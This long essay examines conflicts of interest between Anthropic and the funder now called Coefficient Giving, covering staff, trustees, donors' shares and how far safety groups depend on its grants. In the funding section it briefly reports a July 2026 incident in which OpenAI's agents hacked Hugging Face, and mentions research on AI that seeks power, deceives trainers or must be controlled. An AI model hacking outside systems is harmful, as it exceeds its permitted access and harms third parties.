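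Karnofsky replied that Amodei had made a legally non-binding pledge to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares but had not pledged any of her OpenAI shares. She might pledge more if a compelling reason came up. He regularly opened meetings by mentioning the marriage if he wasn't sure the other person knew. He thought he might give advice without any formal power, or might decide that the conflict ruled him out of this work altogether. He added that much of the advice on standards would come from employees of AI companies, and that they can't be excluded from the conversation even though their conflict is more direct than his.

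He was right about that, but everyone knows that an Anthropic employee works for Anthropic. People may not know whom the head of a foundation is married to. He can fix that by telling them, but many of the people he meets would like a grant, and they will still find it awkward to tell him that his advice suits his wife's company.

Karnofsky seems to have come to a similar view. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) explained that he left Open Philanthropy because he was no longer much involved in grantmaking and people were confused about this. He wanted to get away from the power dynamics of philanthropy, and he thought the organization would benefit from less ambiguity about his role, especially given his marriage. At Carnegie, a foreign policy think tank, he would study how to spot dangerous AI capabilities early and what protections they require.

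He kept his seat on the funder's board "at least for the time being". He has since left the board, but it isn't clear when, so his time on it may have overlapped with his later job at Anthropic.

### Why Amodei kept her shares

Another reader thought the conflict was more alarming at Carnegie, where Karnofsky might influence national policy. This reader guessed that Karnofsky was among the ten or so people who stood to lose the most money if the world paused AI development, and asked whether the couple might sell some of the shares.

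Karnofsky answered that Amodei had no plans to sell or give away her whole stake. He wrote that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried voting rights, so giving them all up could affect how Anthropic was governed. He added that selling would not make him impartial, since he would still be married to the company's president. He said he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away", and that readers would have to decide for themselves how much to discount his work. He also wrote that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares, if it affected them at all.

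His point about the marriage is sound, but it only shows that selling wouldn't be enough. The amount still matters, and it has become very large. According to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the company's share prospectus lists about 241 million shares for Amodei, including options. At the offer price of $83, they would be worth roughly $20 billion, and the fifth she hasn't pledged would be worth about $4 billion. The pledged shares matter too, because someone who plans to give away $16 billion would presumably not want it to shrink to $8 billion.

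The argument about voting rights was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters put to stockholders but no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven founders holds this share, so their control depends much less on their personal holdings than it used to. Amodei could presumably sell many shares and keep her say, unless the founders' company has rules that tie membership to owning stock.

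It is harder to judge whether Karnofsky's proposals would have hurt the share price. He had been promoting responsible scaling, in which a company promises to have certain protections ready before its models reach certain levels of danger. If such voluntary promises delayed regulation, as the first reader feared, they could benefit Anthropic's shareholders. But Karnofsky also wrote that the promises weren't enough and that governments should almost certainly eventually impose something stricter than companies impose on themselves, a position Anthropic's investors would probably not have welcomed.

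### Karnofsky at Anthropic

Anthropic hired Karnofsky in January 2025 without announcing it. The news came out in February, after he updated his LinkedIn profile and Mathews and Goldman asked the company about the hire. His title was "member of technical staff", and he worked on Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. He reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and not directly to his wife or brother-in-law, although Kaplan founded the company with both of them.

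According to Lichtenberg, Amodei's total in the prospectus includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to her husband, Karnofsky. They would be worth up to $22 million at the offer price, minus the cost of exercising the options. Ownership tables of this kind normally count only what a person can acquire within 60 days, so his full award may be larger. The disclosed holding is about a thousandth of Amodei's stake and hardly changes the couple's finances, but it means Karnofsky now has an interest in Anthropic through his own pay as well as his marriage.

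His public statements since then allow a rough before-and-after comparison. As an Anthropic employee, he told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that if he ran an AI company, no particular level of capability would make him stop, but he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In unclear cases he would first ask what a pause could achieve, since rivals might just laugh and carry on. That sounds milder than saying the world would pause if it were up to him. But he was answering a question about one company stopping alone, not everyone stopping together, and he could easily have held both views all along.

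### Muehlhauser's two jobs

Luke Muehlhauser gets far less attention than Karnofsky, though his conflict of interest was arguably more direct. He joined Open Philanthropy in 2015 after running MIRI, and according to his staff page there, he led its grantmaking on AI governance and policy. He was also a director of Anthropic until May 2024, so he both recommended grants to groups working on how governments should regulate frontier labs and helped govern one of those labs.

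Anthropic announced that Muehlhauser was stepping down from its board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser said more specifically that the board seat conflicted with that work and with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy. One commentator didn't accept this, arguing that if sitting on Anthropic's board was incompatible with advocating strong regulation, or if people there thought it looked bad, then something might be very wrong at Anthropic, which claims to want AI development to go safely.

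This objection would require too much of the company. A director owes legal duties to the company and its stockholders, and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets directors weigh the public interest too but doesn't cancel those duties. Strict regulation might be good for the world and expensive for Anthropic, and someone who has to judge it for both organisations has a conflict of interest even if everyone at Anthropic is pleasant about it. It is odder that he and both organisations tolerated the arrangement for as long as they did.

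Others in the same discussion thought he should have stayed on Anthropic's board and left Open Philanthropy instead. One commenter argued that the board mattered more and that Open Philanthropy could easily have found somebody with similar beliefs to run its policy grants. Another noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust was due to take over his board seat that July anyway, so he may not have given up much. The first commenter also had the impression that Open Philanthropy funded few groups doing practical policy work, and that those few mostly worked on things Anthropic supported, such as research on testing AI models and more money for NIST, the US standards agency.

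That impression, if accurate, could be explained by the board seat influencing the grants. It could also be explained by Muehlhauser and Anthropic agreeing about policy, which is likely, since companies don't usually pick directors who strongly disagree with them. Knowing whether his grantmaking changed after he left the board would help distinguish the two explanations. The commenter hadn't noticed a change, but was writing too soon after his departure for this to mean much.

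### The trustees

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that its directors wouldn't answer only to investors. The trustees can't have a financial stake in the company. They elect a share of the board that grew over time and is now a majority. As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, the company's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. A forum commenter soon worked out that all five had links to Open Philanthropy:

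- Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, had earlier started CSET, the think tank where Toner worked, with over $40 million of the funder's money.
- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a global health charity to which Open Philanthropy had given over $100 million in seven years.
- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, had been managing director of GiveWell.
- Zach Robinson had worked at Open Philanthropy for three years, more than half of that time as chief of staff.
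- Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy since 2012 and was married to Ajeya Cotra, who led its AI funding.

The commenter was understandably surprised to see one network take all the powerful roles, but most of these people had no power over grants when they became trustees. If anything, the funder had power over some of them. Bahl had an obvious reason not to annoy Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic, so in principle she might have gone easy on the company to please him. But that explanation relies on a series of assumed motives, and she ran a global health charity whose funding had nothing to do with AI. Christiano's case is more serious because, while he was a trustee of Anthropic, his wife could recommend or refuse grants to its critics.

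Much of this has an innocent explanation. In 2023 few people both worried about catastrophic risks from AI and had experience running large organisations, and Open Philanthropy had spent years finding and funding such people. Anthropic's founders also knew them already. But outsiders were supposed to trust these trustees to stand up to the company, and people whom the company leaders' friends already know and like are not ideal for that.

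Almost all of the original trustees have left. According to the company's explanation, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to take a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar.

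Cuéllar was president of Carnegie, including during the nine months when Karnofsky, the funder's co-founder, worked there. That is his only visible link to the funder, and nothing suggests that Karnofsky recommended him. In August 2026 he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). It matters much more for the trust's independence that a trustee could, after about seven months, take a job at the company he had been overseeing.

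By 21 October 2026 the trustees were Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty. Only Shah has a career connection to the funder's circle, though the funder may have given money to the others' institutions. With Christiano's departure, the trust lost the only trustee who had spent his career on making AI systems safe, who was also among those who had the most ties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

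### Carlsmith's move

Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy from 2019 until the end of October 2025 and eventually led the team that researched its big-picture views on AI. His best-known reports are about AI systems that seek power or deceive the people training them. His research could influence which problems the funder took seriously, but he doesn't describe any role in approving grants. Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design Claude's character and the written principles it is supposed to follow.

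He thought this might be the best way for him to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. Few people had worked on the problem, his background in philosophy suited it, and he wanted to see up close what he had been writing about. He judged that Anthropic probably did more good than harm. Even if it didn't, he thought a person could still do good by working there.

He criticized his new employer more harshly than many outsiders do. He estimated a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future. He didn't think Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, or that any private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He also conceded that Anthropic was already absorbing too much of the safety community's talent, and that this could make people less willing to speak out against the company.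 He was joining anyway, and said he was "biting the bullet" on that point.

So at least one person moved from the funder to the company and kept speaking openly. He had shown the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, but if they tried to soften it, they had little success. He had also negotiated in advance that Anthropic would have to approve anything he published about his work there, but that he could otherwise write freely as long as he spoke only for himself. The arrangement is unusual and he is unusually well known, so his case is weak evidence of what a junior researcher could publish.

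Most of the replies about conflicts of interest concerned an Anthropic employee's shares. One reader asked why he was comfortable taking equity, since someone who evaluates whether a model is safe shouldn't lose a fortune by finding that it isn't. He answered that he had never noticed the value of his shares affecting what he argued for inside the company. Somebody replied, reasonably, that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that he was biased, but thought that his friends, his status and his wish not to hurt anyone's feelings biased him far more than the money did.

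Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real. He decided to take the shares for now and keep thinking about it, because the sum was too large to turn down casually, given what he could donate and the security and freedom it would give him. Another reader argued that many Anthropic employees seemed to share his views on the danger, but the company's lobbying didn't reflect them. If this is right, hiring worried people from the funder's network hasn't made the company argue their case in public.

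### Did Anthropic play down its ties?

In March 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she wasn't an expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the terminology and thought it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization or anything". Both remarks annoyed many effective altruists, and a pseudonymous author, burner2 (2025), collected the evidence against them in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*.

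Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away a tenth of one's income that is closely associated with effective altruism, and Askell was the 67th. Amodei had also written a guest post for GiveWell's blog. burner2 also listed the three trustees at the time, as well as Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, early investors in Anthropic who were among the movement's largest funders. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange later collapsed in a fraud. Many senior employees had worked for effective altruist organisations or still called themselves effective altruists.

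A defender replied that the two quotations came to 44 words, in an article that also mentioned the links to early investors. The defender argued that, in context, they corrected the false impression that Anthropic was an "EA company". burner2 answered that the journalist, not Anthropic, had supplied that context, and that someone who read only Askell's remark might picture a company like Google, where you occasionally run into an effective altruist in the cafeteria.

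burner2 has the better case against Askell than against Amodei. People are free to stop identifying with a movement, and a list of her brother's pledges can't show what she calls herself. Askell was describing the organisation, and in an organisation with those founders, investors and trustees, effective altruism was at least a theme. There was also an obvious motive for keeping some distance, because the movement's reputation had suffered badly from Bankman-Fried's downfall. Still, this was a dispute about a label, and most of burner2's evidence was already public. Neither woman denied that Amodei was married to Karnofsky or that Moskovitz had invested.

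### Who could actually stop a grant

| Person and period | Tie to Anthropic | Power over the funder's grants |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2021 to early 2023 | Husband of its president | Ran the funder |
| Karnofsky, early 2023 to April 2024 | Same | On leave at first; little involvement in grants by the end |
| Karnofsky, from April 2024 | Same, and an employee from January 2025 | None over individual grants; on the board until an unclear date |
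| Muehlhauser, until May 2024 | Director | Led AI governance and policy grants |
| Christiano, 2023 to April 2024 | Trustee | None himself; his wife led AI funding |
| Matheny, Bahl, Shah and Robinson as trustees | Trustees | None |
| Carlsmith, from November 2025 | Employee | None |

In 2022, a group that wanted to attack Anthropic had to consider that Karnofsky could affect its funding, and in early 2024 a policy group had to consider the same about Muehlhauser. None of the critics in these exchanges named a grant that either man had refused or cut because of what someone said about Anthropic, but a group that kept quiet to protect its funding would have given them no reason to. Karnofsky has since left Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser stayed to run the policy grants but is no longer on Anthropic's board.

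The old houseshare, the pledge numbers and the jobs at GiveWell show that these people had known each other for years, agreed about a lot and probably gave each other the benefit of the doubt. Friends can be too kind to one another even when no money is involved. An AI safety researcher with no grant may criticize Anthropic less because a former housemate works there, and cutting the funder's ties to the company wouldn't change that.

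## The funder's donors as Anthropic shareholders

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser could influence grants, but most of the money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, who also owned part of Anthropic for about four years.

Moskovitz bought his shares in Anthropic's $124 million round of May 2021, when the company was a few months old. The size of his investment isn't public. He was supporting groups that might criticise Anthropic, and he stood to lose money if their criticism hurt the company. Some people have argued that the investment created no conflict of interest for Open Philanthropy because it didn't go through the funder. Keeping the purchase separate meant that no grant investigator had to approve it, but it didn't remove Moskovitz's financial interest.

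He also served as an observer on Anthropic's board, according to the New York Times article in Jacobine, though it isn't clear when. Board observers attend meetings but don't vote. They normally see much of what the directors see, but usually don't have directors' legal duties to the company. The role gave Moskovitz less power over Anthropic than Karnofsky had over OpenAI. It may have made him more sympathetic to the company, since he could hear its managers explain their decisions while most grantees had only the announcements. But Toner's two years on OpenAI's board show that seeing a company up close can also make someone less sympathetic to it.

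### The transfer in 2025

Moskovitz and Tuna no longer own the shares. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, said the couple transferred them in early 2025, but some accounts put the transfer in late 2025. Levine's date is better supported because he speaks for the couple, though it depends on his word.

The difference has a limited effect on the couple's finances because, whichever date is used, most of the gain came after they had given the shares away. Anthropic (2025) announced a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025, and Anthropic (2026) put it at $965 billion in May 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83 in November 2026. That is about eight times the September 2025 valuation, although the price of each share rose somewhat less because the company had issued new ones.

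The Times described the stake's current value only as "billions of dollars". A stake worth $4 billion at the offer price, for example, would be just over 0.25% of the company and would have been worth roughly $500 million in September 2025. The value now changes daily with the share price, which opened at $111.50 on 19 November, closed that day at $97.17, and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November.

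Moskovitz and Tuna gave up a great deal by giving away their Anthropic shares. The company's founders have so far only pledged to give theirs away, and its filing calls those pledges "voluntary, revocable". The couple may have received a tax deduction, but that would depend on the shares' value at the time of the gift, so it gives them no reason to care about today's price.

Before the transfer, the donors did have a reason to care, though perhaps not a pressing one. Moskovitz was already very rich from Facebook, and the Anthropic shares were probably a small part of his fortune for most of those years.

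### Does Good Ventures Foundation hold the shares?

Levine wouldn't name the nonprofit. Critics have pointed to Good Ventures Foundation, which is the obvious candidate. Tuna and Moskovitz are two of its three directors, and ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page shows that the foundation received $1.9 billion in contributions in the year to June 2023 and $801 million the year after.

Good Ventures also has plenty of experience with donated shares. According to Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation*, its tax return for the year to June 2023, the foundation sold publicly traded securities for $2.01 billion that had a cost basis of $235 million. This is what we'd expect if donors had given it shares they acquired long ago for very little. It also held $38 million of stock in Asana, Moskovitz's company, so it sometimes keeps shares in businesses he is involved in.

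There are also reasons to doubt that the shares went to Good Ventures. US tax law generally allows a smaller deduction for giving unlisted shares to a private foundation than to a public charity, and Anthropic was unlisted in 2025. A private foundation also has to publish returns that list its investments and large donors, so refusing to name Good Ventures would only have delayed the disclosure. A donor-advised fund would have let the couple recommend grants without publishing such a list.

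The latest Good Ventures tax return that ProPublica lists can't confirm the gift, because it covers the year to June 2024, before either proposed date. A gift to Good Ventures in early 2025 would appear in the return for the year to June 2025, and one in late 2025 would appear in the next return, so those two returns could confirm both the owner and the date. If neither showed the gift, Good Ventures would be the wrong guess. The foundation's 2023 return isn't evidence about Anthropic, although it reports owning more than 2% of at least one business. Filers don't have to name the business on the form, and by Levine's account the couple still owned the Anthropic shares themselves.

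The filings also suggest a link to Anthropic that doesn't depend on the transfer. The foundation's third director is Divesh Makan, and someone of the same name spoke for ICONIQ, the investment firm that led Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025 and co-led the one in May 2026. Neither document connects the two, but they are probably the same person, because the name is uncommon and ICONIQ is known for managing the wealth of early Facebook executives.

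If they are, a director of the funder's main source of money works for a large investor in Anthropic. But he isn't on Coefficient Giving's board, and staff recommendations are nearly always approved, so he probably has very little influence over which safety groups get grants.

### The charities whose votes Dario Amodei holds

Anthropic's filing to go public includes two irrevocable proxies that give Dario Amodei the votes of two other charities that own shares in the company (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The charities still own their shares and benefit if the price rises, but they can't take back the right to vote them.

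Owning Anthropic shares doesn't show that either of the two charities belongs to the funder's network, since about half of the company's staff take part in a programme for donating their shares, and charities can end up holding them. One of the two could be the couple's unnamed nonprofit. The proxies are public exhibits, so the names on them should show whether either charity belongs to the network.

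A match wouldn't change much for grantees, because the worry about the donors concerns the value of the shares, which a proxy doesn't affect. A match would mostly mean that the nonprofit had no vote it could use to push Anthropic towards caution.

A charity with a few billion dollars of ordinary shares could complain publicly, but it couldn't outvote the founders. They control the general vote, which in any case elects only three of the seven directors (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

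### What a fall in the share price would do to grants

After the transfer, the couple no longer stands to profit personally from the shares, but may still have an interest in their price. If the nonprofit pays for grants that Coefficient Giving recommends, a higher Anthropic share price means more money for those grants.

Good Ventures had $7.94 billion in assets in June 2024, and US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year. Suppose a foundation has $7.94 billion in other assets and also holds $5 billion of Anthropic shares. The $5 billion is made up, because the real size of the stake isn't public.

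1. Its assets total $12.94 billion, and a 5% payout comes to $647 million a year.
2. Anthropic's share price halves, so the stake is now worth $2.5 billion.
3. Total assets fall to $10.44 billion, and a 5% payout comes to $522 million.
4. Yearly grants have fallen by $125 million, or 19%.

The yearly loss in grants is the payout rate times the value of the stake times the fractional fall in the share price. At a 5% payout rate, if the price halves, the foundation gives $25 million less a year for every billion dollars of Anthropic shares it held before the fall. Its other assets affect the percentage by which grants fall, but not the dollar amount.

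| Assumed Anthropic stake | Yearly grants before | Yearly grants after the price halves | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $497 million | $447 million | $50 million (10%) |
| $5 billion | $647 million | $522 million | $125 million (19%) |
| $10 billion | $897 million | $647 million | $250 million (28%) |

A halving isn't far-fetched, given how far Anthropic's market value fell within about two weeks of the listing.

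In practice, a foundation's grants don't follow its assets this closely. The 5% is a minimum, and Good Ventures has often paid more. In the year to June 2023, it had to distribute about $197 million, after taxes and adjustments, and it distributed $338 million. It had also built up $271 million in excess payments that it could count towards later years, so the legal minimum wouldn't force it to change its grants every time the market moved.

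Between June 2021 and June 2022, its assets fell from $4.38 billion to $4 billion, yet its charitable spending doubled from $168 million to $344 million. The next year its assets grew by almost half, and spending fell slightly. Over the whole decade, both grew a great deal. The budget therefore seems to depend on the donors' wealth and plans over many years. Even a bad year for Anthropic's shares need not reduce any particular grantee's funding, though a lasting fall could.

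Good Ventures would have an interest in the AI industry even without any Anthropic shares. In June 2023 it held about $193 million of Alphabet, which owns Google, $135 million of ASML, which makes equipment for producing chips, and $68 million of Amazon. Together they made up nearly 7% of its assets. According to Zinner, Google now owns 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon owns 14.6%. These holdings are common among large investors and not suspicious in themselves, but they mean that selling the Anthropic stake would reduce the donors' interest in the success of AI companies without ending it.

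### Could one critic move the price?

If a safety group's report permanently lowered Anthropic's share price by 0.1%, the company would lose $1.5 billion in value, based on its listing valuation. A think tank's report is unlikely to have so large an effect.

If Anthropic's share price fell by 0.1%, a nonprofit with a $5 billion stake would lose $5 million. At a 5% payout, its grants would fall by $250,000 a year, spread over every cause it supports. If the safety group gets 1% of those grants, it would lose about $2,500 a year. But the group also gets more than $6 million a year from the funder, all of which it could lose if the funder took offence. So a grantee that keeps quiet for financial reasons is almost certainly worried about how the people who decide on its grant would react, not about Anthropic's share price. Those people might react badly even if nobody at the funder had ever owned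 a share.

It would make equally little sense for the funder to punish a critic to protect the share price. The $250,000 is small compared with many individual grants. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures gave $5.16 million in a single payment to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Anthropic's share price also moves far more than this for other reasons. It fell 8.5% on its second day of trading, which would have cost the imaginary nonprofit $425 million.

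The incentive is much stronger when a whole policy is at stake. If funded groups persuaded Congress to stop companies from training more powerful models for two years, Anthropic's valuation could plausibly halve, which in the example would cut grants by $125 million a year. An individual researcher has little reason to think about this, but the few people who decide whether the funder should support a campaign for a pause do.

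So if the stake distorts anything, it probably distorts the choice of what to fund. This would be hard to detect, because campaigns that never got a grant often leave no public record.

Even so, the funder's leaders might reasonably choose not to protect the budget. They are supposed to spend the money reducing the risks from AI, and if a pause did that, losing $125 million a year could be well worth it. A defender could add that Anthropic shares are a kind of insurance. They are worth most if AI advances very quickly, which is when safety work needs the most money.

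I think that is a fair case for holding the shares, but it works only if the people in charge would accept a smaller budget when the time came. A grant budget also pays for colleagues' jobs and for projects that people have spent years on, and few organisations find it easy to argue that they should shrink.

### Moskovitz's call to slow down

Moskovitz also distanced himself from Anthropic in the statement to the Times that called on the company and its rivals to slow down. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he said. He had already expressed similar worries in several social media posts.

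This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he wants critics to keep quiet to protect the shares' value. The article came out on the day of the listing, when bad publicity could have been especially damaging to the share price. The shares still closed 17% above the offer price. We can't know where they would have closed without the article, but if a public warning from one of the company's first investors didn't prevent that gain, a grantee's report probably wouldn't have either.

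The statement is weaker evidence about other kinds of criticism. Moskovitz had already given the shares away, so he would no longer lose money personally if their price fell. He also addressed the whole industry, so a researcher who argues that AI companies are moving too fast agrees with him, but one who argues that Anthropic broke a particular promise goes further than he did. One who argues that nobody should have founded Anthropic also implies that Moskovitz shouldn't have invested in it. That is awkward for him even after giving away the shares, because he may still want the investment to have been a good idea.

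There is no public sign that Moskovitz or the nonprofit tried to delay the listing. As a board observer, he had no vote, and Anthropic had already set the price by the time the article appeared.

What the nonprofit does with its shares will be more revealing. According to Canelakes, most existing holders face selling restrictions for up to 180 days, though these could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter 2027 results. The nonprofit therefore probably can't sell most of its stake before spring 2027, although it may have been among the existing shareholders who sold about $2 billion of stock in the offering. If it sells the rest, its budget will no longer depend on Anthropic's share price. If it keeps the shares for years, critics can reasonably ask why a charity funded by a man who wants Anthropic to slow down still has so much money tied to the company's growth.

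## How far safety groups depend on this money

The donors' ties to Anthropic matter to a safety group mainly if it needs their money, as many groups do. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. Estimates of its share range from about a third to nearly three quarters, depending on what is counted, and some groups rely on it far more than others.

### The funder's share of the field

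*AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant seekers, lists funders with rough amounts. By its figures, Coefficient Giving gave $400 million in 2025, or 72% of the total, and the others gave about $154 million between them. For 2026, the digest lists Coefficient Giving at $1 billion out of nearly $1.8 billion, or 56%. Its share falls even though its giving more than doubles, because two other funders are growing faster. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, may direct $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, may give $250 million after giving nothing to AI safety in 2025.

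None of these numbers is exact. The $400 million covers only grants that Coefficient Giving has published, and the Longview forecast doubles Longview's giving for the first half of 2026. The digest counts all the 2025 grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, although *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of those grants at 86%. But Tallinn has said that about half of his giving doesn't appear on the fund's website. If that half all went to AI safety, Coefficient Giving's share for 2025 would drop to about 68%.

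The funder's own totals are a little different. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and a forecast of over $1 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and recruiting people). They probably leave out some policy grants, which would explain why the 2025 figure is below $400 million. They are also commitments, so a three-year grant may count in full in the year the funder approves it.

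An older estimate shows how much Open Philanthropy's share depends on what the total includes. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, used the funds' grant databases and counted only work on risks from advanced AI, leaving out subjects such as privacy, fairness and disinformation. For 2023, it found $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and about $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants and gets much of its money from Open Philanthropy.

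It also estimated what OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, spent on their own safety teams. The estimate multiplied a guess at the number of safety researchers at each company by a typical salary, then roughly doubled the result to cover other costs. That came to $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The remaining sources on its list, such as universities, company grant programmes and individual donors, add about $33 million.

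| Year | What the total includes | Funder's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The three main funds | 57% |
| 2023 | Those funds and the companies' safety teams | 41% |
| 2023 | Every source with a yearly or one-off figure on the same list | 32% |
| 2025 | Philanthropic funders | 72% |
| 2026 (forecast) | Philanthropic funders | 56% |

To judge whether critics are independent, we should leave the companies' own safety spending out of the total, because an outside group that loses its grant can't replace it with the salary budget of Anthropic's safety team and remain an outside group. Without that spending, Coefficient Giving supplied more than half of the money in each of these years. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) likewise puts its share at well over 50% through 2024. Including the companies would make its share look smaller, and more so now than in 2023, because they surely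 spend far more on safety than they did then.

Coefficient Giving also influences money it doesn't own. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that it was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some of whom could give billions. A group that falls out with Coefficient Giving may therefore find that the next donor it approaches asks Coefficient Giving for advice. When a reader asked why groups that seemed good still lacked money, Muehlhauser answered that some were trying to diversify their funding, and that money from elsewhere was scarcer than money from Coefficient Giving. He also mentioned limited staff time and a high bar for grants, so a funding gap doesn't necessarily mean disapproval.

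Coefficient Giving has also reduced the number of people who must approve a grant. It says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. This speeds up decisions and means a group's income can depend on two people's opinions of it.

### What individual groups receive

Grant records show what the funder gave a group but not what everyone else gave it, so they don't show what share of the group's funding that was. They do indicate how hard the money would be to replace, for example when a group's yearly grant is compared with the $35 million that SFF gave its 89 recipients in total in 2025.

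| Group | Recent grant from the funder | Average per year | Compared with SFF's 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million over two years | Over $35 million | Over 100% |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | $22.7 million | 65% |
| FAR.AI | $28.7 million over three years | $9.6 million | 27% |

Redwood studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to misbehave. OpenAI brought it in to help analyse a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Open Philanthropy supported Redwood from early on, giving it $9.42 million in 2021. In 2022 it gave another $10.7 million over 18 months, or about $7 million a year. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported a further $36 million in November 2025. The $70 million came less than a year later.

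Redwood has also received money from SFF, but SFF's entire budget would not quite cover the new grant. Alexander Berger told Smith that this kind of safety infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He was talking about philanthropy in general, but very few philanthropists could give Redwood a grant this large.

Epoch AI collects data on AI progress and tests models. It is unusually open about its income, and its *Our funding* page lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving's contributions from March 2025 to October 2026 total $34.6 million. The latest, $22,732,096, is almost a third of the $68 million renewal, so the funder probably pays it in yearly instalments. The renewal is more than double what Epoch had received from the funder over the previous four years. Many of the jobs Epoch adds in the next three years will presumably depend on whether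 the funder renews the grant again.

FAR.AI researches how to make AI systems trustworthy. According to the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, its September 2025 grant from Open Philanthropy pays for a larger technical team, a fellowship programme and a new governance team. Open Philanthropy had also given it $460,000 in July 2023. SFF's average AI safety grant was $274,000 at the time of the 2025 overview, so FAR.AI would need about 35 such grants a year to replace this funding if it ended.

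This growth is partly the idea of Coefficient Giving, which encourages its strongest grantees to plan for larger budgets, higher salaries and more computing power. The funder has also started creating groups itself, including Resolution, an alignment research organisation that received $160 million, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. There are good reasons to do this if dangerous AI may be only a few years away, but a group that grows fivefold on one donor's money becomes more dependent on that donor, even if nobody wanted that.

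80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that steers many people into AI safety, says Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. "Primary" normally means the largest, so Coefficient Giving could provide 40% of the funding or 90%. The writer of 80,000 Hours' article on grantmaking disclosed having worked at Coefficient Giving.

The Center for AI Safety's dependence is harder to judge. It received a $4 million grant in April 2023. Good Ventures' tax return for the year to June 2023 also lists a $5.16 million payment to the Center, which must be a separate sum, so the funder's network supplied about $9 million in a fairly short period. That was a lot for a young group, but it doesn't show how much the Center depends on the funder in 2026.

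Palisade Research, which studies AI systems' ability to hack and deceive, has received smaller sums. Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* records two grants totalling $2.1 million. Losing this funding would hurt Palisade, but a few other donors could plausibly replace it.

METR, which tests what frontier models can do, has a wider range of donors. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, to which Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. METR's donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. One donor could still be paying for most of the work, but METR clearly has others to ask.

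METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* described a less strict earlier policy, under which METR would accept gifts from individual lab employees, with limits that included excluding senior decision-makers and keeping such gifts below half of its funding. METR still uses a large amount of free access to the companies' models. This saves it money, but a company could withdraw the access, so METR would depend on the labs even if it replaced a donor.

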